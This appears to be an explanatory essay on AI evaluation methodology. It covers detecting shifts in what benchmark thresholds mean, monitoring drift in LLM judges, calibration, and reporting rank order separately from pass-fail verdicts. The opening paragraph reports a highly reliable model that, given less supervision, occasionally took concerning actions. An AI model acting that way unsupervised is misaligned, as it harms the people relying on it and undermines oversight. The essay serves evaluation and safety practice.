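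Better behaviour can create more opportunity for harm. A passage from Anthropic's report, reproduced in *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, says that staff used the model more widely because of its unprecedented reliability, often giving it more freedom to act and less human supervision. It rarely failed, but when it did, some of its actions were quite concerning. TheZvi concludes in *Claude Mythos* that a model can be the best aligned so far and also the one whose failures are most dangerous. If a new model goes wrong half as often per task but performs ten times as many unsupervised tasks, it will go wrong five times as often in total. It would correctly rank above the old model by failure rate, but it would not be safer to deploy.

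## How a shift in a threshold's meaning is detected

A developer can't settle whether a score of 70 still means what it used to by comparing ranks on the old and new leaderboards, because a change that preserves the order leaves every rank correlation at 1. In the example of five systems, Kendall's tau would still be 1 if the test's makers had raised the difficulty from 3 to 6 instead of 4, although the best system would then score only 27.

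An ordinary correlation coefficient depends on the size of the scores, but adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it. In *Who Drifted*, telling a judge to mark more strictly lowered its helpfulness scores by an average of 0.152 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the correlation between its old and new scores was 0.90. For verbosity, the correlation was only 0.60, although the average changed by 0.025. Someone who monitored only correlations would have worried about verbosity and left the helpfulness threshold unchanged.

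Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, similarly found that a judge's scores for whole systems can be mostly right in order but wrong in level. They had a cheap judge and an expensive judge score the answers that five configurations of Llama models gave to 4,961 chat prompts. On average, the cheap judge's raw scores ordered 91% of the pairs of configurations the same way the expensive judge did. But the 95% confidence intervals around those raw scores never contained the expensive judge's average score.

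Detecting a shift requires something that stays the same while the test changes, such as an old system, a task or an answer that people have already marked.

| Method | What it detects | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring old systems again | A change in the test that alters their scores | Old systems that still run | Changes that affect only newer systems |
| Comparing anchor tasks | Tasks that have become easier or harder than the rest | Unchanged tasks and results from many systems | A change that all the anchors share |
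| Re-scoring fixed answers | A changed judge | Stored answers, preferably with human marks | Changes in the tasks or the harness |
| Comparing scores with trusted labels | A wrong level for a particular system | Fresh labels for each system | Errors that cancel out in the average |
| Comparing scores with outcomes | A false link between level and consequence | Records of what systems did in use | Harms too rare to count |

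### Scoring old systems again

The most direct method is to run some old systems, unchanged, on the new version of the test. Their abilities are the same as before, so a systematic change in their scores must come from the test. Evaluators can then use that change to convert scores from one version to the scale of the other, which is called linking.

Suppose a developer re-runs systems B and C from the example. B's score falls from 27 to 12 and C's from 50 to 27.

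1. The developer converts each score *S* to a logit, ln(*S*/(100 − *S*)). B goes from −1 to −2, and C from 0 to −1.
2. Both systems have fallen by 1, so the new version is harder by 1 on the logit scale.
3. The old threshold of 70 has a logit of 0.847. Subtracting 1 gives −0.153.
4. Converting back gives 100/(1 + e^0.153), or 46.2.

A score of 46.2 on the new version is therefore equivalent to 70 on the old one. System D, which passed the old version with 73, scores 50 on the new one and passes again.

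The logits matter because systems don't all lose the same number of points on the test. B lost 15 points and C lost 23. A developer who subtracted the average loss of 19 from the old threshold would get a new threshold of 51, which D would just miss.

Subtracting a constant works only if the curve has the same slope in both versions. If the slope may have changed, the developer has to fit a line, new logit = *a* + *k* × old logit, using at least two systems. In the earlier example, where very easy and very hard tasks halved the slope, B's logit moves from −1 to −0.5 and C's stays at 0. This gives *a* = 0 and *k* = 0.5, so the threshold of 70 becomes 60.4. METR's re-scored models would also need a line, since the weakest ones did worse and the strongest did better.

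A line can always be fitted perfectly to two systems, so at least three are needed to show that the relationship isn't linear. The estimates are also noisy. If each version has 100 independent questions and the slope hasn't changed, the fall of 1 has a 95% margin of about ±0.48. The converted threshold could then be from 35 to 58, so D, at 50, could be above or below it. With 1,000 questions in each version, the range narrows to between 42 and 50.

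### Anchor tasks that change difficulty

Re-running whole systems shows that a test has changed but not which part changed. Many test makers therefore carry some tasks over from one version to the next. These anchor tasks can link two versions even if no system was run on both.

In this invented example, analysts estimate the difficulty of five anchor tasks from the results of one year's systems, then again from the next year's. Each time, they set the scale's zero at the average ability of the systems tested.

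| Anchor task | Difficulty in year 1 | Difficulty in year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −1.8 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 0.0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.6 | −0.9 |
| 5 | 2.0 | −0.8 | −2.8 |

The first four tasks look easier by about 0.8, as expected if the second year's systems were 0.8 more capable on average. Task 5 has become easier by much more, perhaps because its solution appeared online. Psychometricians call such a change item parameter drift. If the analysts kept task 5 in the calculation, the average change would be −1.2, and the new systems would seem 0.4 more capable than they are. Any threshold converted with that figure would be 0.4 too low.

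A check for such a shift has to allow for error in the estimated difficulties. If 30 systems each attempt a task of medium difficulty once, the standard error of its estimated difficulty is about 0.37, and the standard error of the change between two years is about 0.52. Only a task whose estimated difficulty changes by more than about 1 will stand out.

A task has differential item functioning when two groups of systems at the same overall level have different chances of solving it. Suppose analysts compare only systems with total scores between 40% and 60%. Of 20 released before the task was published, 6 solve it, and of 20 released afterwards, 15 do. The odds of success are 6 to 14 for the older group and 15 to 5 for the newer one, a sevenfold increase. The Mantel–Haenszel method repeats this comparison at each level of total score and combines the results. It works only if the total scores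 are mostly sound. If half the tasks have leaked, the newer systems' totals are inflated too, so the method compares them with older systems that are actually more capable.

Results from a single new model can't show that a task has drifted, because models change a great deal on individual questions. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) gave 2,000 multiple-choice questions to successive versions of two small models, asking each question ten times. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher overall than Qwen 2.5, but it did reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254.

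Cacioli borrowed the test for reliable change from clinical psychology, where it shows whether a patient has improved by more than measurement error would explain. It divides the change in a question's success rate by the standard error of such a change, and counts the result as reliable if it is beyond 1.96 in either direction. For the Qwen models, a difference of two correct answers in ten was enough. That is lenient for questions of medium difficulty. A model with an even chance of answering correctly would differ by at least two between two identical sets of ten attempts about half the time. But most of the changes were far larger. Among the questions that changed, the median shift was nine answers in ten. (The counts for the other pair, Llama 3 and 3.1, are less dependable, since the paper implies 426 changed questions in one place and 591 in another.)

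The questions were identical for both versions, so these changes came from the models. They would still look like drift to an analyst who had only the two sets of results. The analyst can tell the difference by comparing unrelated models. A corrected answer key or a leaked solution should shift the results of many models in the same direction, but the changes in the Llama pair were almost uncorrelated with those in the Qwen pair (*r* = 0.11).

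The choice of anchor questions affects how difficult new questions appear. Qwen 3 did worse in law and better in physics, economics and psychology, while Llama 3.1 did worse in physics and better in the other three subjects. If the anchors were all law questions, Qwen would appear to have become weaker, and new questions would seem easier than they are.

### Telling a changed judge from a changed system

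When a judge marks a system's answers, a fall in scores may mean that the system has got worse or that the judge has become stricter. The fastest way to check the judge is to have it mark old answers again. Because the answers are fixed, any systematic difference from the earlier marks must come from the judge.

*Who Drifted* turns this idea into a continuous monitor for a company whose chatbot a judge scores every day. Before monitoring begins, the company sets aside some answers that people have marked, and calculates the judge's usual gap from the human marks. During monitoring, the current judge re-scores one randomly chosen anchor answer after every few new ones. With the judge's score *y* and the human mark *h* both between 0 and 1, the rescaled gap is

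*g* = (*y* − *h* + 1)/2,

which is 0.5 when the two agree. The monitor keeps a running tally that starts at 1, and multiplies it after each anchor by

1 + λ(*g*₀ − *g*),

where *g*₀ is the usual gap and λ is a stake chosen from earlier results only. It works like a series of bets that the judge has become stricter. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair and the tally has no tendency to grow. A second tally bets that the judge has become more lenient.

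In the main experiments, the judge marked five qualities, so there were ten tallies, and each raised an alarm on reaching 100. If the judge hasn't changed, each tally has at most a 1 in 100 chance of reaching 100, however long the monitoring lasts. The chance that any of the ten raises a false alarm is therefore at most 10%.

Suppose a judge that used to agree with the human marks starts scoring every anchor 0.15 lower. The gap falls from 0.5 to 0.425, and with λ = 1 each anchor multiplies the tally by 1.075. The tally reaches 100 after 64 anchors. If the judge re-scores one anchor for every five new answers, the alarm comes after 320 new answers.

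A separate tally looks for a decline in the new answers themselves. Two alarms can then produce three verdicts.

- If neither alarm goes off, nothing has changed.
- If the anchor alarm goes off first, or within a set number of answers after the other one, the judge has changed.
- If only the alarm for new answers goes off, or the anchor alarm comes too late, the system has changed.

The second rule needs a waiting period because a stricter judge also lowers the scores of new answers. Those scores may set off their alarm before the anchor scores set off theirs, and the monitor would then wrongly conclude that the system had gotten worse. In simulated streams of assistant answers, the stricter instructions caused this mistake in 29 of 120 runs when the monitor waited for 50 answers, but in only 10 when it waited for 300. On summaries, where the same instructions lowered scores more, the longer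 wait reduced the mistakes from 5 to none. A large change in the judge is easier to identify because the anchor scores set off their alarm sooner.

The number of anchors matters just as much. The monitor used 200 anchors, one after every five new answers. With 50 anchors, one after every 20 new answers, it wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge's scores had been artificially shifted, by 0.25. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge was harder to detect, since it raised most scores by less than 0.08. On assistant answers, the monitor detected the replacement in all 60 runs with the larger anchor set and in 4 with the smaller one. It never attributed this change to the system, but it was very unlikely to, because the alarm for new answers responds only to falling scores.

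A simpler test, which *Who Drifted* describes as standard practice, did badly. It compares the latest anchors with the baseline after every new observation, at the 5% significance level each time. With so many tests, a false alarm is bound to happen eventually. The test raised one in 75% of the streams of assistant answers in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the betting method.

The method has three main weaknesses. It pools anchors from all topics, so it may miss a judge that has changed only on one topic, such as programming. If the judge changes and the system declines at the same time, the method attributes the change to the judge, and the decline stays hidden until someone re-establishes the baseline. It also treats the human marks as permanently correct, so if people's idea of a helpful answer changes, a judge that reflects the new idea will appear to be wrong.

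An alarm also doesn't supply a new threshold. To set one, the company has to measure how far the anchor scores have moved, separately for each quality. The stricter instructions lowered helpfulness scores by 0.152 and complexity scores by 0.043, and raised verbosity scores slightly, so the correction for one quality would be wrong for the others.

Landesberg and Narayan propose two optional checks on a fixed set of answers. One calculates Kendall's tau between the judge's old and new rankings, with a *p*-value from random reshuffling. This would catch a judge that has started to prefer a different style, but it would miss one that lowers every score by 0.15, because the ranking would stay the same and tau would be perfect. The *p*-value is also little help if it tests whether the two rankings are related at all, as such *p*-values usually do. With 200 answers, a tau of 0.1 would be significant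 even though the rankings would have very little in common.

Unlike the first check, the second responds to changes in level. It detects lasting changes in the residuals, which are the differences between the trusted labels and the scores predicted from the judge. One version keeps a running total of the residuals, which rises or falls steadily once they become mostly positive or mostly negative. A developer who relies on a threshold needs this second check, whatever the result of the first.

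### Comparing scores with trusted labels

Re-scoring a fixed set of answers shows whether a judge has changed, but those answers may not resemble a new system's. A judge that scores last year's systems accurately may overrate a new one that writes longer or more flattering replies. Checking for this requires fresh labels on the new system's answers.

Landesberg and Narayan's main method detects a shift in two stages. The first fits a curve that converts the cheap judge's scores into the expensive judge's, using a small sample of answers that both have scored. The curve is not allowed to decrease, and it preserves the average. This calibration reduced the typical error in a configuration's score from 0.083 to 0.023. In the second stage, the expensive judge scores perhaps 50 to 200 answers from each new configuration, and the method tests whether the average residual is zero. If the residuals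 have a standard deviation of 0.2, scoring 50 answers gives an 80% chance of detecting an error of 0.08, and scoring 200 gives the same chance of detecting an error of 0.04.

The curve came from one configuration and passed this test on three others, including a larger model and one with different instructions. It failed on the fifth, whose instructions were to confuse and mislead the user. The converted scores ranked that configuration correctly but put it 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. No check on the order would have found the error, yet the configuration would have wrongly passed if the pass mark fell between its correct score and its converted score. In a smaller experiment on programming tasks, GPT-4o-mini overrated its own answers by 0.065, which is a good reason not to let a model set its own level.

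Scores near a threshold can be wrong even when the average residual is zero, because scores that are too high at one end of the range can balance scores that are too low at the other, as with a calibration slope below 1. Landesberg and Narayan suggest testing each tenth of the score range separately where this matters. They also warn against converting scores outside the range that the labelled sample covered, because the curve is flat there. Unusually capable systems, which capability thresholds are meant to identify, could easily produce such scores.

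The trusted labels in the main experiment came from GPT-5, so the results show that a cheap judge can substitute for an expensive one, but not that either agrees with people. The standard may also shift if the expensive judge's developer updates that model.

### Whether one correction fits every metric

Human labels are expensive, so it would help to calculate one correction and apply it everywhere. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) provides evidence on whether this works. People and two judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, scored 242 conversations between automated voice agents and telecom and retail customers. The agents ran in three configurations, with different amounts of information about the user. The table shows the human score divided by the judge's score, across both judges and all three configurations.

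| Metric | Telecom | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient use of turns | 0.83–0.97 | 0.76–0.90 |
| User experience | 0.47–0.56 | 0.44–0.53 |
| Safety of irreversible actions | 4.0–6.1 | 1.2–1.8 |
| Reaching the goal despite speech-recognition errors | 0.12–0.27 | 0.38–0.66 |
| Precision of confirmation requests | 2.1–4.3 | 0.49–1.9 |

The judges' user experience scores were roughly twice the human scores in both domains, so halving them would bring them fairly close in both. Their efficiency scores need little correction. But the safety metric needs correcting by a factor of about 5 in telecom and 1.5 in retail, and goal achievement needs a correction in the opposite direction.

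When the agents had no information about the user, people gave them safety scores of 0.98 in telecom and 0.67 in retail. The published ratios imply that GPT-5, the judge, gave about 0.16 and 0.38, which reverses the order of the two domains. No formula that preserves the order of GPT-5's scores, linear or curved, can therefore make them match the human scores. Multiplying GPT-5's retail score by 6, the factor that corrects its telecom score, would give 2.3 on a metric where the human averages never exceeded 1.

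The human scores in these ratios come from one of three annotators, so some are unreliable. In one telecom configuration, the three put the average number of turns an agent needed to recover from an error at 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9. A correction based on any one of them would reflect the annotator's scoring as much as the judge's. The gap on the telecom safety metric is much more reliable, since all three annotators gave scores far above the judges'. Singh and colleagues compared averages rather than individual conversations, so their figures can't show whether a correction would work for conversations near a threshold.

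A company that uses a judge in several domains should therefore fit a correction for each metric in each domain, and merge two corrections only after checking that they agree.

### Withdrawn models, leaked anchors and empty regions

Linking requires running old systems, which companies regularly withdraw. A hosted model can also change while keeping its name, and re-running it then no longer provides a fixed reference. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends tracking panels of models locked to exact versions. Models with downloadable weights suit this best because an evaluator can keep a copy indefinitely.

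Evaluators can prepare for a system's withdrawal by storing every answer it gives, along with the score. A new judge can then score the stored answers after the system is withdrawn. But stored answers can't show how the system would have done on new tasks or in a new harness.

Leaked anchors cause errors that are harder to notice. If new systems have trained on the anchor tasks, they will do better on those than on the fresh ones. The linking calculation will then overestimate both the systems' level and the difficulty of the fresh tasks. This makes the converted threshold too low, which is dangerous when the threshold is a minimum score on a safety test. A check for item drift catches one leaked task among many sound ones, but if all the anchors leak together, none stands out.

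Answers with published human marks have the same weakness. The experiments in *Who Drifted* used public datasets, and a new judge may have been trained on such data. It could then reproduce the human marks on the anchors while marking everything else differently, and the monitor would not detect the change.

Keeping anchors private reduces this risk, but they still age, and evaluators eventually have to replace them. To do this safely, evaluators use the old and new anchors side by side for a while so that they can link one set to the other. Each link adds error. If one link has a standard error of 0.24, as in the example with 100 questions, a chain of four has a standard error of about 0.49.

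The converted threshold is even less certain when few systems score near the original one. B and C scored 27 and 50 on the old test, well below the threshold of 70. If the developer uses them to estimate the slope as well as the shift, the uncertainty grows rapidly above 50, and the converted threshold could be anywhere from about 20 to 75. Using D and E, which scored 73 and 88, narrows this range to between 30 and 63. But a threshold for dangerous capability is often higher than any existing system has scored, and older models with downloadable weights, which are the easiest to keep, tend to be the furthest from it.

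### Comparing scores with outcomes

Linking can restore the level that a threshold used to represent, and human labels can correct a judge. But only outcomes can show whether systems at that level still have the consequences that the threshold's label describes.

A shift in a threshold's meaning is easy to detect when outcomes are frequent and easy to record. Suppose a firm lets coding agents work unsupervised if they score at least 60 on a test, because engineers accepted 80% of the changes made by earlier agents with that score. The firm can keep recording the acceptance rate for agents that score between 55 and 65. With 100 changes, the rate has a margin of error of about 8 points, so a fall to 65% would be clear. The firm can then re-run an old agent to find the cause. If the old agent's score has risen, the test has become easier. If its score hasn't changed, the cause is probably outside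 the test, perhaps because the firm now gives agents more difficult work.

Serious harms are too rare for this approach. After *n* independent uses with no observed failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Confirming a label that means fewer than one serious failure in 10,000 tasks would therefore take about 30,000 tasks without a failure, all by systems near the threshold. Developers replace their models so often that few will collect that many on one version, and pooling several versions assumes that they fail at the same rate.

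When a threshold triggers effective precautions, those precautions remove the evidence needed to check it. For example, if doctors treat every hospital patient above a certain predicted risk, the treatment prevents some injuries and the predictions then look too high. Similarly, if a developer adds safeguards to every model above a danger threshold, a lack of incidents could mean that the safeguards worked or that the models were never dangerous. Telling these apart requires an experiment with the safeguards off and a harmless substitute for the real danger, as in Hong and colleagues' trial with novices.

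## Whether order and thresholds should be reported separately

Most evaluation reports give one score, and readers use it both to compare systems and to decide whether a system has passed a threshold. The argument for reporting rank order and threshold results separately is that they require different evidence, that evidence for one doesn't establish the other, and that readers will draw both conclusions from a single score unless the evaluator tells them which it supports.

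### Different evidence

*ECBD* (2024), a framework for designing benchmarks of language systems, defines validity as how well the evidence supports an intended interpretation of the results for an intended use. On this definition, validating a test for one purpose does not validate it for every other. The framework treats rankings and categories such as "biased" as different forms of results. An evaluator who publishes a ranking has to run all the systems under comparable conditions, on enough tasks to tell them apart. To claim that a system is above a danger threshold, the evaluator needs to know what systems with that score can do.

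Ranking models and checking them against a threshold may require different runs of the same test. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of governments and the EU), advises evaluators to use the same graders and scoring criteria for every model. But it allows different prompts when the aim is to find out what a model can do at its best. A score from one fixed prompt may therefore be suitable for a leaderboard but understate a model's ability too much for a safety decision.

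One objection to reporting order and thresholds separately is that the evidence for the two overlaps too much. An error that affects some models more than others can change both their order and which of them pass a threshold. Li and colleagues found that interactions between the factors they varied, including those between model and settings, accounted for 41% to 54% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks. Distortions that affect every model equally may be an exception, since they can move scores across a threshold without changing the order.

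The same error can still affect the order and the verdict differently. Suppose three systems should score 62, 75 and 90, and the threshold is 70. If the judge gives the weakest system 10 points too many, it passes the threshold but stays in third place. If the judge instead gives the middle system 20 points too many, it moves into first place, but it passes either way. An evaluator needs to measure such errors only once, but must then compare them with the gaps between systems to check the order, and with each system's distance from the threshold to check its verdict.

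### Whether one claim can stand in for the other

A correct ranking doesn't show that a threshold is in the right place, and models can pass a threshold consistently while their ranking changes. Li and colleagues ran three models on ToxiGen, a test of recognising hate speech, under 48 combinations of settings. With a threshold of 50%, every model passed under every combination, but the rankings from different combinations agreed only weakly, with an average tau of 0.13. The models always passed because the threshold was so low. Each model's lowest score was 50.5%, about what guessing would score on a test with two possible answers.

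People who rely on a well-understood reference system can object that order is sometimes enough, as under the EU's rule for "similarly safe" models.

A comparison with a reference system depends on separate evidence about that system, so a report should give that evidence and its date on one line and the comparison on another. The comparison also fails when a new system ranks between two references that experts judged differently. If experts cleared a system that scores 40 and required safeguards for one that scores 70, the order alone can't show whether a system that scores 55 needs safeguards.

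### What readers do with one number

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department (ISED) expects clear evaluation reports to help officials and others assess risks, compare systems and decide on deployment. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) adds that evaluation results increasingly inform credentials, regulatory compliance and insurance. An insurer who reads a score of 83% wants to know whether the system is safe enough to cover, but the evaluator may have run the test only to compare models.

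Careful wording may not prevent misreading. Oh (2026) warns in *Position*, a paper on claims that exceed their evidence, that people may take even "ranks first on this benchmark" as a claim of general superiority. All this describes how people use reports but doesn't measure how often they misread them. An experiment that showed readers the same result with and without a threshold line would test whether the line reduces misreading.

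Developers can base a decision on all the evidence, so that no single threshold determines it. METR did this with GPT-5.6 Sol, and xAI's latest framework relies on an overall judgement. But to weigh a test result against other evidence, a safety team still has to know how much the result should change its mind.

Suppose the team thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. On the original test, 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones score above the threshold. By Bayes' rule, a score below it reduces the probability of danger from 20% to about 3%. The test's developers then make it harder, so that only 50% of dangerous models and 2% of harmless ones score above the same threshold. A score below it now reduces the probability only to about 11%. If the team still assumes 3%, it will underestimate the probability of danger by a factor of about four.

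The objection does have merit when a threshold only triggers a closer look. If a false alarm leads to a week of extra testing, a rough, cautious threshold is good enough, and the report should state that the threshold is meant only to trigger further review.

### Thresholds without outcome data

Perhaps the most serious practical objection to separate reporting is that nobody can calibrate a threshold for rare harms, because the outcomes needed to check it don't exist. A separate line for the threshold may seem pointless if evaluators can't fill it in.

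Evaluators can check much of the link from score to capability using old systems, stored answers and human marks. For ordinary uses, they can also study the link from capability to consequence. For example, *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) tests whether the rankings from commonsense benchmarks carry over to practical tasks that need similar reasoning, and whether those benchmarks add information beyond general measures of capability. The paper studies order, but the same tasks could also show how well systems with a given score perform.

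For severe harms, the link to consequences will often remain a matter of expert judgement. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) recommends openness about such gaps. It examines five widely used configurations of benchmarks for AI agents and finds that nobody has assessed the validity of their grading in a form that its model can use. It advises saying so, rather than assuming that the grading is valid or inventing a figure. CrowS-Pairs, a test of social bias, has no accepted pass mark, so Li and colleagues similarly mark its threshold entries as not applicable and warn readers not to take the blanks as evidence of stability.

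"Not assessed" could become a phrase that evaluators copy into every report and readers ignore. A more useful entry would name the missing evidence and the decision that depends on it.

A different worry is that extra statistics create false assurance. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%. The interval accounts for chance in which questions were on the test, but not for a lenient judge or a mistaken label. Suppose the pass mark is 80% and the judge gives 5 points too many, so the correct score is 78%. With 100 questions, the interval still includes scores below 80%, but with 10,000 it narrows to about 82.3% to 83.7%, and a reader will be confident that the system passed when it should have failed.

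Evaluators can reduce this danger by stating which errors each interval covers. A report from NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The statistical models it recommends can also estimate how difficult each question is. But evaluators can't use them to show that success on those questions makes a system dangerous, so the uncertainty line should also list the errors that haven't been quantified.

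### Rules in medicine, banking and education

Researchers who publish a clinical prediction model have to report order and level separately under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting guideline. Its 27-item checklist covers models built with traditional statistics or machine learning. Researchers should state how they measured discrimination (order), calibration (level) and clinical usefulness, explain their choices, and give performance estimates with confidence intervals. The guideline sets no minimum value for any measure, so a paper on a poorly calibrated model can comply if it reports the poor calibration.

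AI evaluators are short of cases as well as outcomes. A hospital has thousands of patients to check, but an evaluator may have only 40 AI systems. Many of these will be successive versions of one model, so they provide less evidence than 40 unrelated systems would.

Bank regulators go further than TRIPOD+AI by making calibration a condition for using a model. Under the Basel Framework, a set of international banking rules, a bank may use its own credit ratings to calculate how much capital it needs. The ratings must separate borrowers meaningfully by risk, with at least seven grades for companies that aren't in default. The bank must also estimate each grade's probability of default, compare it regularly with the actual default rate, and show that the difference is within the expected range.

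For example, a grade with 1,000 borrowers and an estimated default rate of 1% should have about 10 defaults a year. If 25 borrowers default, the estimate is probably too low, even if the grades are correctly ordered by default rate. But recessions cause many defaults at once, so a bad year doesn't prove that the estimate was wrong.

The closest comparison for dangerous capabilities is a bank portfolio with hardly any defaults. A bank with 200 large borrowers, each with a 0.1% chance of default per year, expects only one default in five years. The Basel rules require banks to add a margin of caution to their estimates, based on the likely size of the errors. An AI developer could do the same by setting a danger threshold at the low end of its plausible range. But "default" has an agreed definition, which includes being more than 90 days late with a payment, whereas "helps a novice" has none.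 Banks also hold capital to absorb unexpected losses, and no similar reserve exists for a biological attack.

Educational testers have the most specific rules about thresholds. Under the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published by three American professional associations, test makers should document how and why they chose a pass mark, report the measurement error near it, and estimate how many candidates would get the same pass-or-fail result if they retook the test. If they keep one scale over many years, they should also check periodically that it is stable, which amounts to a check for threshold drift.

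AI evaluators have one advantage, since they can run an unchanged model on the same test a hundred times, while a pupil who retakes a test remembers the questions. But pupils resemble earlier pupils far more than new AI systems resemble old ones. Anchor questions that work for one year's pupils will probably work for the next year's, but a new training method can make some AI tasks easy and leave others as hard as before.

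### Proposals for AI evaluations

Paul proposes labelling each claim by its type, so that readers can see what evidence it needs. Of the two types in his abstract, rankings of methods need only reliability, while capability claims need validity, which he describes as generalisation beyond the benchmark's own distribution. The labels would stop an evaluator from presenting a high score as proof of a general skill. But reliability alone doesn't give rank-order validity, since a test can repeatedly reward the wrong thing. The scheme also has no separate type for thresholds. A capability claim could be valid in Paul's sense, because the skill extends to new tasks, even if the score chosen as the danger threshold is far too high.

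The disclosure card that Li and colleagues propose does separate the two properties. It records the settings, the score, and the range of scores under other settings, and it lists what the evaluator didn't vary. One line is for the stability of the ranking among a stated group of systems. Another is for the stability of the pass or fail verdict, at thresholds that come from outside the study. The measure for the verdict is the chance that two different combinations of settings, picked at random, disagree. If a share *p* of *n* combinations gives a pass, this chance is

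2*n* × *p*(1 − *p*)/(*n* − 1).

For one model on TruthfulQA, 24 of 48 combinations gave a score above 50%, so two combinations would disagree 51% of the time.

This line shows whether a verdict stays the same when the settings change, but not whether the threshold's label is true. On ToxiGen, the measure was zero only because the threshold was so low. Li and colleagues acknowledge that developers can game the card by choosing favourable settings, and suggest that an authority other than the developer would need to govern a stronger version.

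Using the same settings isn't enough to reproduce a score. When Li and colleagues ran one model with nominally the same settings in three evaluation packages, it scored 46.0%, 61.7% and 67.7% on TruthfulQA, because the packages score different kinds of answer. The model would have failed a 50% threshold in one package and passed it in the other two.

Oh focuses on claims that a model is the "state of the art". For pairs of leading models on ten public leaderboards, he tested whether the model with the better average also won on more than 60% of the tasks, whether its lead was more than negligible compared with the variation between tasks, and whether it stayed ahead when up to a fifth of the tasks were removed. The share of pairs that failed at least one test ranged from 39% on a general knowledge benchmark to 75% on a forecasting one. These rates are high partly because failing a single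 test was enough to be counted. Oh presents the tests as ways to judge the strength of a claim, and doesn't require models to pass them.

Oh proposes matching the wording to the evidence, for instance by writing "achieves lowest average error" and giving the share of tasks won. He points to GRADE, a medical framework that rates the quality of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. He expects little change unless conferences and journals adopt such rules, because authors who make modest claims compete with others who don't. His proposal needs no new experiments, so it is easy to adopt. But it covers only comparisons between models, and calibrating a threshold usually requires new experiments.

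NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft has a part on analysing and reporting results, but the announcement doesn't mention thresholds. According to Executive Gov, a trade publication, the draft advises evaluators to quantify uncertainty, qualify their claims and avoid overgeneralising. Following this advice would improve statements about both order and thresholds.

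The International Network's guidance builds on the NIST draft and excludes the interpretation of results. It recommends human or other baselines, so that readers can tell whether a score of 10% is good or bad, and tells evaluators to check the grader for bias and calibration. A threshold needs a calibrated grader, but calibrating the grader doesn't establish what a system at the threshold can do. ISED's list of what to report includes the purpose of a test, the version of the judge and the limits of the result, but not a decision threshold.

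Such a line could fit in two newer NIST drafts. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a method for designing assessments around an organisation's own goals and is open for comment until 6 October 2026. The other draft, from July, contains templates for public documentation of AI systems.

### A specimen report

The report below describes how an invented system, Heron 2, performed on LabPlan, an invented test of planning laboratory work. Experts set a danger threshold of 60 on version 1. The test's makers have since released a harder version 2, and the evaluator has converted the threshold to the new version using three old systems.

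| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To compare Heron 2 with three rivals, and to decide whether it needs extra safeguards |
| Version | LabPlan 2, 400 tasks, one attempt each; judge J-4; standard harness, release 3.1; Heron 2 as released on 3 March |
| Score | 53% (95% interval 48% to 58%) |
| Order | Below Osprey (64%) and above Plover (38%); tied with Egret (51%). Under a second prompt, Heron 2 and Egret changed places and all other pairs kept their order (tau 0.67) |
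| Threshold, score to level | 60 on version 1 corresponds to 48 on version 2 (95% interval 44 to 52). Heron 2 is probably above it, but the difference is not statistically clear |
| Threshold, level to consequence | Not assessed. Six biologists chose 60 by judging the tasks of version 1. No trial has measured how much systems at this level help a novice |
| Anchors | Three unchanged systems scored 40, 55 and 70 on version 1, and 29, 42 and 59 on version 2. Of 300 stored answers with human marks, the judge passed 10 that people had failed and failed 8 that people had passed |
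| Uncertainty | The intervals cover the choice of tasks. They do not cover leaked tasks, better prompts or errors in the biologists' judgement |

The three old systems' scores fell by 0.49, 0.52 and 0.48 on the logit scale. Applying the average fall of 0.50 to the threshold lowers it from 60 to about 48. The intervals treat all the results as independent.

A laboratory choosing a system would read the order line and could choose between Heron 2 and Egret on price. A safety team that saw only the score of 53 and remembered the old threshold of 60 would conclude that Heron 2 needs no extra safeguards. The threshold lines would show the team that Heron 2 is probably above the level the biologists had in mind. If the team applied a margin of caution like the banks', it would use the low end of the converted range, 44, and add the safeguards. It would also know that this decision depends on six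 people's judgement, and that a trial with novices would be the most useful next experiment.
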